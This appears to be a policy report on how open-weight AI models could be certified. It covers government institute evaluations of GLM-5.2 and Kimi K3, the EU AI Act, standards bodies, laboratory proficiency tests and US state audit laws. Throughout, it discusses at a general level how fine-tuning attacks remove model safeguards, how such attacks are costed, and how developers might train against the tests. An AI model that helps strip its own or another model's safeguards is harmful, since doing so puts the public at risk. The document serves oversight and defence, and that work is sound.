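All these safeguard tests used prompts, and CAISI did not test any version of the model with its built-in safeguards removed. It calls its results a "lower bound" on how easily people could misuse the model, and warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks.

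The warning is correct, but CAISI had the weights and could have measured the problem. It may have thought it obvious that the refusals could be removed. An estimate of the cost would still have been informative, since a safeguard that costs $200 to remove is different from one that costs $200,000. CAISI also didn't measure how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon, so its report doesn't support claims about how durable the safeguards are or about the model's worst-case capability in biology.

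### Kimi K3

The two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 came closer to a test before the weights were released. Moonshot launched the model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on July 23, a week after the launch and four days before that deadline. AISI allows about a week for its lightest tier from start to finish.

They ran two hacking tests. The first, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it on about 20 tasks. The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models,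 and completed the attack in one of 10 attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real companies should be harder targets.

The hosting arrangements limited the institutes' choice of tests, a problem that CAISI had avoided with GLM-5.2 only because the weights were already public.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | CAISI | AISI and CAISI |
| Timing | Finished three weeks after the weights came out | Published four days before the weights were due |
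| Access | Downloaded weights on CAISI's own servers | Hosted model |
| Subjects | Hacking, biology refusals, agent security, software, science, mathematics | Hacking |
| Fine-tuning attack | None | None reported |

The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 24%, but CAISI's report two weeks earlier put it at 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points. Neither report explains the difference, which probably comes from the test setup. This gap hardly matters for a ranking, but if a certificate had a danger threshold of 22%, the model would pass on one score and fail on the other.

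The assessment also contains no advice on whether Moonshot should publish the weights. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later published them. The company did not have to wait for the results, and the institutes could not have stopped the release.

### The White House framework

In the summer of 2026 the US government began building its own review process, in which CAISI has a peripheral role. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before giving other "trusted partners" access.

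The order concerns hacking. It calls for a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST, and the order doesn't mention CAISI. The order also specifies that none of this authorizes compulsory licensing.

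Under the EU's code of practice, about thirty days is appropriate for most evaluations. But the order covers only how good a model is at hacking, which doesn't establish whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning or how capable it could be in the worst case. A classified pass mark would be even harder to check than OpenAI's unpublished thresholds for High capability.

The government showed the framework to industry on August 4. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it defined a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. It excluded open models and stated that nothing in it should restrict them once released. Developers would submit near-final versions, and the government would keep them in high-security environments and log who used them. Officials from several agencies would review them.

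Those precautions suit closed models, but excluding open ones is harder to justify on safety grounds, since nobody can recall published weights. Officials seem to have had doubts too. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that they told companies the same day that they were considering adding open-weight models. WIRED reported on August 12 that the White House planned to include frontier open-weight models, and a day later PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described the change as still in preparation.

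It is unclear whether this happened. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported on August 4 that the government had no plans to publish its AI model evaluation framework. The government finalized the framework in August but still hadn't published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then a coalition from the left and right was asking for publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the preview had largely left out open-source developers, who would have the most to learn from it.

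On October 13, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework would cover. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes a description of covered models as highly capable, general-purpose and at least equal to today's most advanced ones. An open-weight model could fit that description. A search found no later announcement that the framework covers open-weight models, and no report of the government reviewing one under it.

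Even a wider framework would miss many of the most important models. CAISI's candidate for the most capable open-weight model in June was Chinese, and so is Kimi K3. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The framework depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government, which Amazon probably does but Moonshot has less reason to do.

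It is unclear how voluntary the process is for American companies. Forlini reports that in June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before they returned. The Center for American Progress therefore calls the framework licensing in all but name. But this kind of pressure would work on open-weight models only before their weights are published, and the framework, as Axios described it, did not cover them.

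### The EU's power to evaluate

The EU has a legal right to test models, which the British and American institutes lack. Article 92 of its AI Act allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can request access through an interface or other technical means, and can fine a developer that refuses. The law also applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, so in principle it covers Moonshot as well as Mistral.

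The Act allows such an evaluation only to check whether a developer is following the law when its documents are insufficient to tell, or to investigate serious Europe-wide risks. A developer can't use it to apply for a certificate. The findings would concern legal duties, and a developer could meet all of them even if a few hours of fine-tuning removed its model's safeguards.

Since June 1, 2026, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts has supported this work. TNW reports that at least 80% of the members must come from the EU or associated EEA and EFTA countries, and no more than three can come from any one country. If the panel finds that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can issue a "qualified alert", which triggers the Commission's powers to investigate. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

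An alert about an open-weight model will often come too late, after people have downloaded and modified the model. The panel would be more useful before release, for example by advising the AI Office on which attacks a developer should have to report. TNW also points out that the EU's arrangements don't settle who pays for the computing, a large part of the cost of a fine-tuning attack.

### Whether a government is independent enough

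An institute sells nothing to developers, so it isn't compromised by a need for repeat business, as a hired red team is. It has a public duty to warn people, and the GLM-5.2 report shows it can publish unflattering results without asking the developer. Some of its staff can also handle secrets that a university could not.

AISI does have ties to industry. Its vice-chair once led OpenAI's governance team, and one of its research directors came from Google DeepMind. It would be hard to find people who know how to attack these models without hiring from the companies that build them. A bigger problem is that AISI also wants to be a "constructive partner" that helps developers improve their safeguards. If it advised Heron's developer on a safeguard and then certified that safeguard, it would be judging its own advice. It would need separate teams for advising and certifying, or would have to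 give up one of those jobs.

Like METR, AISI depends on developers' goodwill for early access, which may be one reason for it to avoid verdicts. If it became a certifier without a right of access, it could end up with fewer models to test.

Government institutes face their own pressures, and CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly this year. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, which Transformer links partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In early September NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still running CAISI as well, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026).

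The government also interfered with what CAISI could publish. In May, the Commerce Department removed details of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the executive order. The pause was short or partial, since the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments came out in July. Both models are Chinese, though, so the assessments don't show whether CAISI is free to publish unfavorable findings about American ones.

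Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Secretary in August to justify these decisions. He also cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which it was assigned to study under the administration's own AI plan. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration, but the leadership changes are publicly documented.

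A certifier has to be able to refuse. Suppose Heron's developer is an American company that the White House is promoting as an answer to Chinese models, and CAISI finds that $200 of fine-tuning removes Heron's safeguards. An acting director whom the administration can replace at any time would find it hard to publish that. CAISI would also have trouble refusing to certify a Chinese model, because even if it had sound technical reasons, many people abroad would see the refusal as trade policy. AISI has had a steadier history, but it also sits inside a government department, and its director is a former adviser to the prime minister.

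Governments have protected other bodies against this kind of pressure, for instance by giving central bankers fixed terms and the legal right to set interest rates without a minister's approval. An institute that certified models would need similar protection, with a director whom ministers couldn't dismiss over a result, a duty to publish refusals as well as passes, and a budget that didn't depend on that year's policy.

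Without a new law, an institute could still test a model and let another body issue the certificate. The rules for certifiers already require different people to do the testing and make the decision. AISI could spend a month fine-tuning Heron and report that its testers had raised the laboratory exam score from 35 to 50 for $50,000. The certifier would then decide whether 50 was low enough. AISI would not have to call Heron safe, but it would have to let others rely on its results, which its refusal to give warranties currently discourages.

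The institutes could also start with models that are already public, which they can test without anyone's permission. CAISI had GLM-5.2 running on its own servers within three weeks of release. If it had then removed the safeguards and published the cost in dollars, but not the instructions, buyers and regulators could have compared that cost with the cost for Z.ai's next model. Certifiers would also have had a tested method to use on the model after that, before its release.

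## Could standards bodies and certification companies do it?

Standards bodies write requirements, and checking products against them is a separate job. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, leaves that checking to independent certification bodies, many of them private companies that the product's maker hires.

### From a standard to a certificate

A coffee pot gets its certificate at the end of a chain of steps. Heron would go through the same ones.

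| Step | Who does it | What it would produce for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A committee of a standards body | The requirement, such as a harmfulness score of at most 0.2 after up to $50,000 of tampering |
| Test method | The same committee or another one | Instructions on attacks, number of runs, test questions and grader |
| Test | A laboratory | A report that the most harmful copy of Heron scored 0.15 |
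| Decision | A certification body | A judgment on whether the report is sound and 0.15 meets the requirement |
| Certificate | The certification body | A signed statement with the file's fingerprint, the harms covered, the attack budget and the date |
| Follow-up | The certification body, with a laboratory | New results that confirm the certificate or lead the body to withdraw it |

The certification body would follow ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers. BSI, the UK's national standards body, which also owns a certification business, summarizes the standard's requirements as competence, consistent operation and impartiality. These requirements apply to all kinds of products, so they don't cover how to attack Heron. That knowledge has to come from the test method and the laboratory. An experienced certification company with perfect records could still certify a model that a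 good team would break in an afternoon, if its laboratory was bad at fine-tuning. The laboratory could also be a red team, a university group or a government institute, as long as the person who decides on the certificate took no part in the tests.

A certifier would depend less on developers' goodwill for early access than government institutes such as UK AISI and CAISI do, because it could refuse to certify a model it hasn't been able to attack. This would give it leverage only over developers that want a certificate.

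Open weights also make one part of certification easier. Certifiers of physical products often inspect the factory because later units may be worse than the one they tested. Every unmodified copy of Heron is identical, so one set of tests covers them all. Follow-up would consist of testing the same file against new attacks as they appear.

Certification could start without an official standard. BSI notes that product certification can also rely on "other normative documents", so a group of laboratories or insurers could write its own requirement and test method. ISO is revising its guidelines for such certification schemes, and its joint committee with the IEC, the international electrical standards body, is drafting a version for AI, ISO/IEC 42007. A private scheme could start sooner than an official one, but one written by developers would deserve less trust.

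### What the standards bodies have published

A search of documents from ISO/IEC, the European bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and NIST found no test of whether safeguards survive fine-tuning.

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, counts 44 published standards and 48 in development at the ISO/IEC committee on AI. The major ones cover subjects such as terminology, data quality, bias and transparency. No title on the list mentions fine-tuning, tampering or open weights, though a standard could include a clause on the subject without mentioning it in the title. The most likely place for a fine-tuning test is ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI, some of which is still in development.

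CEN and CENELEC, which write standards for most European industries, have a joint AI committee, JTC 21. It had published 18 documents by July 2026 and was working on 35 more, many of them to support the EU's AI Act. None of the listed titles mentions fine-tuning. The drafts on cybersecurity and on conformity assessment (checking products against requirements) are the most likely to touch on it.

Some of these will become harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. But according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the intended users are organizations that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software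 for screening job applicants. Heron is a general-purpose model, so even a complete set of these standards might not apply to it until someone built it into such a system.

ETSI, which began as a telecommunications standards body, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in 2025. The standard requires developers to test every model they release as part of a security assessment. It doesn't specify which attacks to test or set a pass mark, and it recommends independent testers without requiring them. A developer could probably meet the testing requirement by trying some hostile prompts on its own model.

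The standard also requires AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, which it defines as attempts to manipulate a model with crafted inputs. Fine-tuning a downloaded copy changes the weights, not the inputs, so this definition leaves out the attack that matters most for Heron. The standard does cover malicious training data, but mainly as a risk to the data a developer collects. ETSI warns that some of its requirements for developers apply less to open-source models.

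Its requirement that developers publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they make available would be useful for Heron, because a certifier needs those hashes to identify the weights.

NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) deals more directly with fine-tuning. It suggests training models so that safeguards are harder to remove by later fine-tuning, but gives no test for whether this has worked. It says that "few techniques exist" for judging whether safeguards are adequate in real conditions.

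The draft contains good advice for anyone writing such a test. Red teams should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would, and should consider every level of access, including access to the weights. If they have fewer resources than the attacker, the developer should make their task easier. Developers should also consider leaving a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning after a release. But the guidelines are voluntary, and a certifier can't check whether a developer "considered" something. A committee would have to turn the advice into numerical requirements.

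NIST's later drafts cover other kinds of measurement. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, deals with tests that software can run and grade, and says such tests can't meet every objective. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government AI institutes, limited its July guidance in the same way. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) gives evaluators a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. That could help the first laboratory to test Heron, but a second might design a different test and reach a different verdict.

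The newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comments until February 22, 2027. The US government has adopted the term "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI is now CAISSI, according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people do a task. They could help a committee decide where to set the danger threshold for a worst-case capability claim, but they don't by themselves show how much work it takes to remove a safeguard.

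### Certifying the company instead of the model

Companies can already be certified to one AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It covers an organization's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews it uses to control its work on AI. Auditors read records and interview staff to check whether the company has such a system and follows it. The rules for these auditors differ from those for product certifiers. ISO recommends that they follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, and ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, adds requirements for auditing AI management systems.

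The certificate names the organization and the activities that the audit covered. A certificate for Heron's developer might show that the company assesses the risks of each model before release, but it wouldn't show that Heron's refusals survive $200 of fine-tuning. The developer could carefully test the refusals, find that they fail, record the result and publish the weights anyway without breaking its own rules. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss knowing that its refusals wouldn't survive, though it had a defensible reason.

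A management-system certificate normally runs for three years, with yearly audits. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026 and GLM-5.3 on August 14, according to NIST. A developer that kept up that pace would release about 18 models under one certificate, and the auditors wouldn't have to attack any of them.

Such a certificate still has some value because auditors could check whether the company's policy requires a fine-tuning attack before each release, and whether the Heron team ran one. That would make it harder for a developer to skip the test when a deadline is near. But a buyer who sees "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on Heron's download page may easily think the certificate covers the model file. EN 18286, the quality management standard that JTC 21 published in 2026, has the same limitation because it too covers the company's processes.

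### How long a standard takes

JTC 21 has been slow. It was already at work in January 2024, but the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment were still drafts in July 2026. In April 2025, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) told readers to expect delays. Later that year the Commission was pressing for the standards, which CEN and CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* calls "long-overdue". In October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

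ETSI was faster, and had a head start because it drew on a British public consultation, according to slides by Scott Cadzow, who works on ETSI's AI standards. It published the text as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a European standard that December. National standards bodies then had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it. Even this faster route took 17 months from first publication to the adoption deadline.

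NIST doesn't need dozens of countries to agree, but its misuse guidelines have also moved slowly. The first draft came out in July 2024 and the second in January 2025, and NIST's list of the center's news shows no final version.

Attacks change much faster than standards do. If a committee had started work in August 2024 and copied its list of attacks from the first TAR paper, Qi and colleagues' re-evaluation would have shown by that December that the list was too weak. By the middle of 2026, other researchers had published attacks that need no fine-tuning. A committee that took two years would have finished with a test that a weak safeguard could pass.

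Slow revision does less harm in standards about conduct. ISO/IEC 17065 dates from 2012 and replaced a guide from 1996. Its rules on impartiality could be improved slowly because conflicts of interest don't change much from year to year. But a list of attacks may be out of date in months, which is a problem if it's in a document that takes years to revise.

### A stable standard and a changing attack suite

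One solution is to put the testing rules and the attacks in separate documents. The standard would contain the rules that rarely need updating, such as requiring a laboratory to report its worst result, repeat its attacks with different random seeds, and state the attack budget in dollars. It would refer to a suite of attacks that a small group could update every few months. *TamperBench* could supply the first version of the suite.

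Under the ETSI standard, a reference that gives a date or version number applies only to that version, and a reference that gives neither applies to the latest version. So if a standard told laboratories to run a named attack suite without specifying a version, it would cover new attacks as they were added to the suite, with no need for another vote on the standard. Smartcard certification similarly keeps the EU's guidance on scoring attacks separate from the general security standard that evaluators use.

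Heron could pass version 3 of the suite in March and fail version 4 in June with no change to its weights, so the certificate would have to name the version. Developers might object that the requirement would keep changing, and they could fairly ask for some notice before a new version applied. But there is little reason to give notice of an attack that is already public, because attackers can use it immediately.

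The people who maintain the suite would have a lot of power. They could price small developers out of certification by adding one very expensive attack, or let a model with weak safeguards pass by leaving out an attack that would defeat them. They would need published rules, for example that the suite includes any attack that a second team has reproduced.

The arrangement also fits poorly with European harmonised standards. The Commission reviews a standard before giving it legal weight, so later changes to the attack suite would escape that review. The Commission could insist on a fixed version, but then its list of attacks would go out of date again. A suite that keeps changing is easier to use in a voluntary certificate.

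Developers might also train against the test, as TAR's inventors did with one attack, so a laboratory would have to keep some attacks and harmful examples secret. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST service that will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data. The same approach could work for tampering tests, with a trusted body holding the secret part. Outsiders couldn't check that part, so the laboratory should report the public and secret results separately.

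A standard could also skip the list and require a result, such as a harmfulness score of at most 0.2 after a skilled team has spent $50,000 trying to raise it by any method. This wouldn't go out of date, but the outcome would depend heavily on the team. The best design probably combines the two, with the laboratory first running the current suite and then spending the rest of the budget on its own attacks, designed for Heron's particular safeguard.

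### Who writes the standard

The committee that sets the pass mark and attack budget determines which models can get a certificate, so its membership matters. Companies that sell closed models might favor a test so demanding that no open-weight rival could pass. Developers of open-weight models might argue for an attack budget that their current safeguards can withstand.

In Europe, national standards bodies vote on CEN and CENELEC standards. ETUC (2026) told a meeting of committee officers that only "professional" standardizers can afford to take part, and that it doesn't have 34 experts, one for each member country. It has a right to give its opinion on standards, but said that right has "limited teeth". *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, from the EESC, an EU advisory body, calls for funding so that small companies, unions and civil society can participate. The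 mix of experts on JTC 21 has also come up in an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about EU institutions.

JTC 21 has tried to widen participation by setting up a task group on inclusiveness, whose co-chairs in 2025 came from ETUC and from ANEC, which represents consumers. But the measures to speed up the late standards limit participation by giving the drafting to a small group of experts who were already active. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus.

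An independent open-source developer could join through a national body. Luxembourg's AI commission, for example, has 28 delegates and gives them access to both the European and the ISO/IEC committees. The work takes time, and an independent developer has no employer paying for it, as company delegates do. Readers usually have to buy ISO/IEC standards, but ETSI and NIST publish theirs for free.

NIST is easier to reach, because anyone can comment on a draft by email. The AI Alliance, a coalition for open AI development that IBM and Meta launched, commented on the first draft of the misuse guidelines and says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. That gave open developers a voice, though mainly through an organization with large corporate backers. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and 17 other civil society organizations commented on the benchmark draft. They asked for civil rights principles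 and for tests in areas such as housing and lending. These requests are reasonable but have little to do with tampering.

However, commenters can't vote, and NIST decides what to adopt. NIST said it didn't plan to publish the feedback on the benchmark draft, so outsiders may not learn whose advice it took.

A committee on fine-tuning resistance would also need people who break safeguards professionally, and there are few of them. Most published attacks come from academics, who get credit for papers but very little for attending committee meetings. Paying a few of them to maintain the attack suite would cost far less than the attacks themselves, and they would be less likely than the developers to leave out an attack that works.

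## Who would check that the testers are competent?

A certificate for Heron would rest on the work of one laboratory. If that laboratory reports that Heron's harmfulness never rose above 0.15, the certification body needs some reason to think that a better laboratory wouldn't have raised it to 0.60. Other industries check laboratories through accreditation, in which an outside body inspects the laboratory, and proficiency testing, in which an organizer sends the laboratory samples for which the organizer already knows the correct results.

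### How accreditation works

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires trained staff, suitable equipment, methods that the laboratory has shown to work, an estimate of the uncertainty in its results, and records detailed enough for someone to repeat a test.

An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or NIST's NVLAP program in the United States, checks that a laboratory meets the standard. Its assessors read records, interview staff and watch them work. At Heron's laboratory, they might ask someone to rerun a fine-tuning attack, then check whether the result matches the report.

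Accreditation covers only a listed set of tests, called its scope. Accreditation for multiple-choice benchmarks doesn't show that a laboratory can fine-tune models competently. For open-weight models, the scope should also state the largest model the laboratory can attack.

ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, bars them from advising or competing with the laboratories they assess. It requires a full reassessment at least every five years, with checks in between. That is a long interval in a field where outsiders overturned the first claims about TAR in four months. But the standard allows a "flexible scope", under which a laboratory can update its methods without asking for approval each time, so it could add new attacks as they appear.

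Accreditation is good at catching disorganized laboratories. Assessors can confirm that a team ran 40 trials and reported the worst result, as its written method requires. They would find it much harder to tell whether a more inventive team would have defeated the model's safeguards, which is what a reader of the certificate most wants to know.

### A proficiency test for tampering

Medical laboratories in the United States routinely take proficiency tests. For most regulated analyses, an organizer sends the laboratory five samples three times a year, and the laboratory has to get 80% right. For blood groups it has to get all of them right, because a mistake can kill a transfusion patient.

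A test for this field could work similarly. The organizer prepares 20 protected open-weight models and, for each one, knows an attack costing less than $5,000 that defeats the safeguard. Each candidate laboratory gets the weights, a description of the harms to look for, $5,000 of computing per model and a deadline. It scores a point by returning a copy of the model that complies with harmful requests and keeps at least 90% of its general ability. The organizer grades that copy on fresh questions, so a laboratory can't score by guessing that a model is weak.

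The weaknesses should vary. Some models might fail after ordinary fine-tuning with the right settings, and others only with certain random seeds, after pruning, or through an attack on their internal representations. A few should need an attack designed for that defense, since Zloczower and colleagues used such attacks to beat defenses that had survived fixed ones. The organizer couldn't reuse TAR or RepNoise, because published papers explain how to break them. It would have to make new models for each round and keep the answers secret.

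The set should also include a few models that nobody has managed to break. Otherwise candidates would know that every model has a flaw and would keep looking until they found one, which laboratories don't do for paying clients. These extra models wouldn't count toward the score, and a laboratory that broke one would have found a previously unknown flaw.

The organizer should also record how much each successful attack cost. Suppose the organizer's own attack on a model cost $500 and a candidate's cost $4,500. The candidate found the weakness, but on a real certificate it would have overstated the cost of removing the safeguard ninefold.

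A laboratory might assign its best people to the exam and its newest to ordinary work. To prevent this, the organizer could ask a cooperative developer to pose as a normal customer and submit one of the weak models, which is easy to disguise because a model is only a file.

Government institutes would be well suited to organizing these tests. UK AISI doesn't want to call any model safe, but as an organizer it would only have to report how many planted weaknesses a laboratory had found.

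### What score would justify trust

A perfect score on 20 models supports only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the laboratory finds at least 86% of weaknesses like these. The reasoning is the same as for the 60 failed attacks on Heron. A laboratory that finds 86% of such weaknesses would still get a perfect score about 5% of the time, since 0.86^20 is about 0.05. Lower scores support much weaker claims.

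| Weak models found | Lowest detection rate the score supports, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 19 of 20 | 78% |
| 18 of 20 | 72% |
| 16 of 20 | 60% |

Requiring a perfect score would be unfair to good laboratories, though, because one that finds 95% of weaknesses would get 20 out of 20 only 36% of the time. Combining the scores from three rounds helps. A score of 57 out of 60 supports a detection rate of at least 88%, slightly higher than 20 out of 20 does, and the same laboratory would reach it about 65% of the time.

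Whether 88% is enough depends on what share of the submitted models are weak. If developers submit 100 models, 90 of them might have a weakness that an attacker could exploit within the certificate's budget. That share is plausible because nearly every published safeguard has failed so far. A laboratory that finds 90% of weaknesses would catch 81 of the weak models and pass the other nine along with the ten sound ones, so nine of its 19 certificates would be wrong. If only half the submitted models were weak, the same laboratory would pass five weak models and 50 sound ones, and one certificate in 11 would be wrong.

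A detection rate of 99% would largely solve the problem, but a laboratory would have to find about 300 weaknesses in a row to prove it had reached that rate. Having two laboratories attack every model is more practical. If each finds 88% of weaknesses and their misses are independent, only about 1.5% of weak models get past both. In the pessimistic case, roughly one certificate in eight would then be wrong.

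A score of 57 out of 60 therefore seems a reasonable requirement for a laboratory that tests a model alongside a second one, but not for a laboratory that certifies a model alone. The calculation also assumes that the two laboratories' mistakes are unrelated. If both ran only *TamperBench*, they would miss the same weaknesses, so the second laboratory would add almost nothing.

A laboratory that scores badly is clearly not ready, but one that scores well may still miss weaknesses unlike the planted ones, such as those exposed by a new type of attack.

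### What the laws ask of testers

Lawmakers have started writing rules about who may check AI developers. California and Illinois passed laws in 2026, Congress has a bill called the FRONTIER Act, and the EU has a code of practice for general-purpose AI. None of them requires a proficiency test.

| Rule | Who decides that the checker is competent | What the checker examines | Duty to hire one |
|---|---|---|---|
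| California SB 813 | A state agency | Risks of an AI system or model | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, within the law's requirements | Compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks | Yearly, from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | The developer, within the bill's requirements | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Yearly, if enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The US Commerce Department | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Continuous, if enacted |
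| EU code of practice | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | The model | For companies that signed, with exceptions |

### California's SB 813

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. It lets California's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows universities and non-profits to apply as well as companies, so an academic group or METR could become an IVO.

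The agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish its requirements. The law sets no date for the first designation, so California may have no IVOs before 2028. Each applicant must describe its qualifications and propose the benchmarks and methods it would use. The agency must at least consider whether the applicant can assess risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for instance if the IVO's conduct raises doubts about its competence.

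An IVO may charge the developer reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for passing Heron but doesn't remove the pressure to win repeat business.

The law doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and the agency must state on its website that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any model. An audit would count as relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm, which may be developers' main reason to buy one.

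Its wording also leaves it unclear whether applicants must show that they can test models before release. The minimum criteria concern an applicant's abilities "with respect to an AI system or model in operation". On a narrow reading, an unreleased Heron isn't in operation, so an applicant would only have to show that it can assess models already in use. On a broader reading, a model that runs on the developer's servers for testing is in operation too.

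The law doesn't stop an IVO from testing an unreleased model under either reading. Its definition of an IVO refers to "an AI system or model" without the extra words, and its list of criteria is only a minimum. But under the narrow reading, a designation would be no evidence that an IVO can do the tests that matter for open weights. The agency could settle this by adding a criterion about testing weights before release, and it could also require a proficiency test. The law requires the agency to align its procedures with existing assurance standards where practicable, which is a good reason to use ISO/IEC 17025.

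A different problem is who will write the criteria. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It needs their knowledge, but those companies will be the IVOs' customers.

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A buyer could use the registry to see who offers audits, but meeting those three standards doesn't show that an auditor is skilled at breaking safeguards. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the framework is a first step toward a system in which more audits are required or expected.

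### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois went further by making audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027. From January 1, 2028, every "large frontier developer" must hire an independent auditor each year. The law firm Cooley says the term covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

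DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the act's audit rule as the first state requirement for third-party audits "of AI models". That wording is misleading, because the auditor checks the company rather than its models. Under the law, a large developer has to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor reports on whether the developer has complied with these requirements, assesses its internal controls and recommends improvements.

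Suppose Heron's developer promises in its framework that staff will test the model's refusals with 500 hostile prompts before each release. The auditor confirms from the records that staff ran the tests and reports that the company complied. The auditor does not have to find out that $200 of fine-tuning removes the refusals. If the developer had promised a malicious fine-tuning test, the auditor would have to check that the company ran one, but not whether the test was any good.

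That leaves the framework's content largely to the developer. Cooley's summary says that a framework must cover the use of third-party evaluators, so outside testers could have a role, but the law doesn't require them to fine-tune anything.

Auditors need appropriate expertise and have to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Those standards are suited to checking records, not to tampering tests, so an accounting firm with a few AI specialists could probably qualify.

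The public will see a summary and a redacted report. According to DLA Piper, the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted version. Yearly audits also suit open-weight models poorly. If a company published Heron in February and its auditor arrived the following January, people would have had 11 months to download and modify the model.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would create a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license IVOs. As set out in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), duties grow with the size of the developer:

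| Tier | Threshold | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | None, but must publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Also had revenue over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Also had revenue over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

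The middle tier's audit resembles the one in Illinois. The auditor doesn't need a license, only demonstrated competence and experience with people who know frontier model safety.

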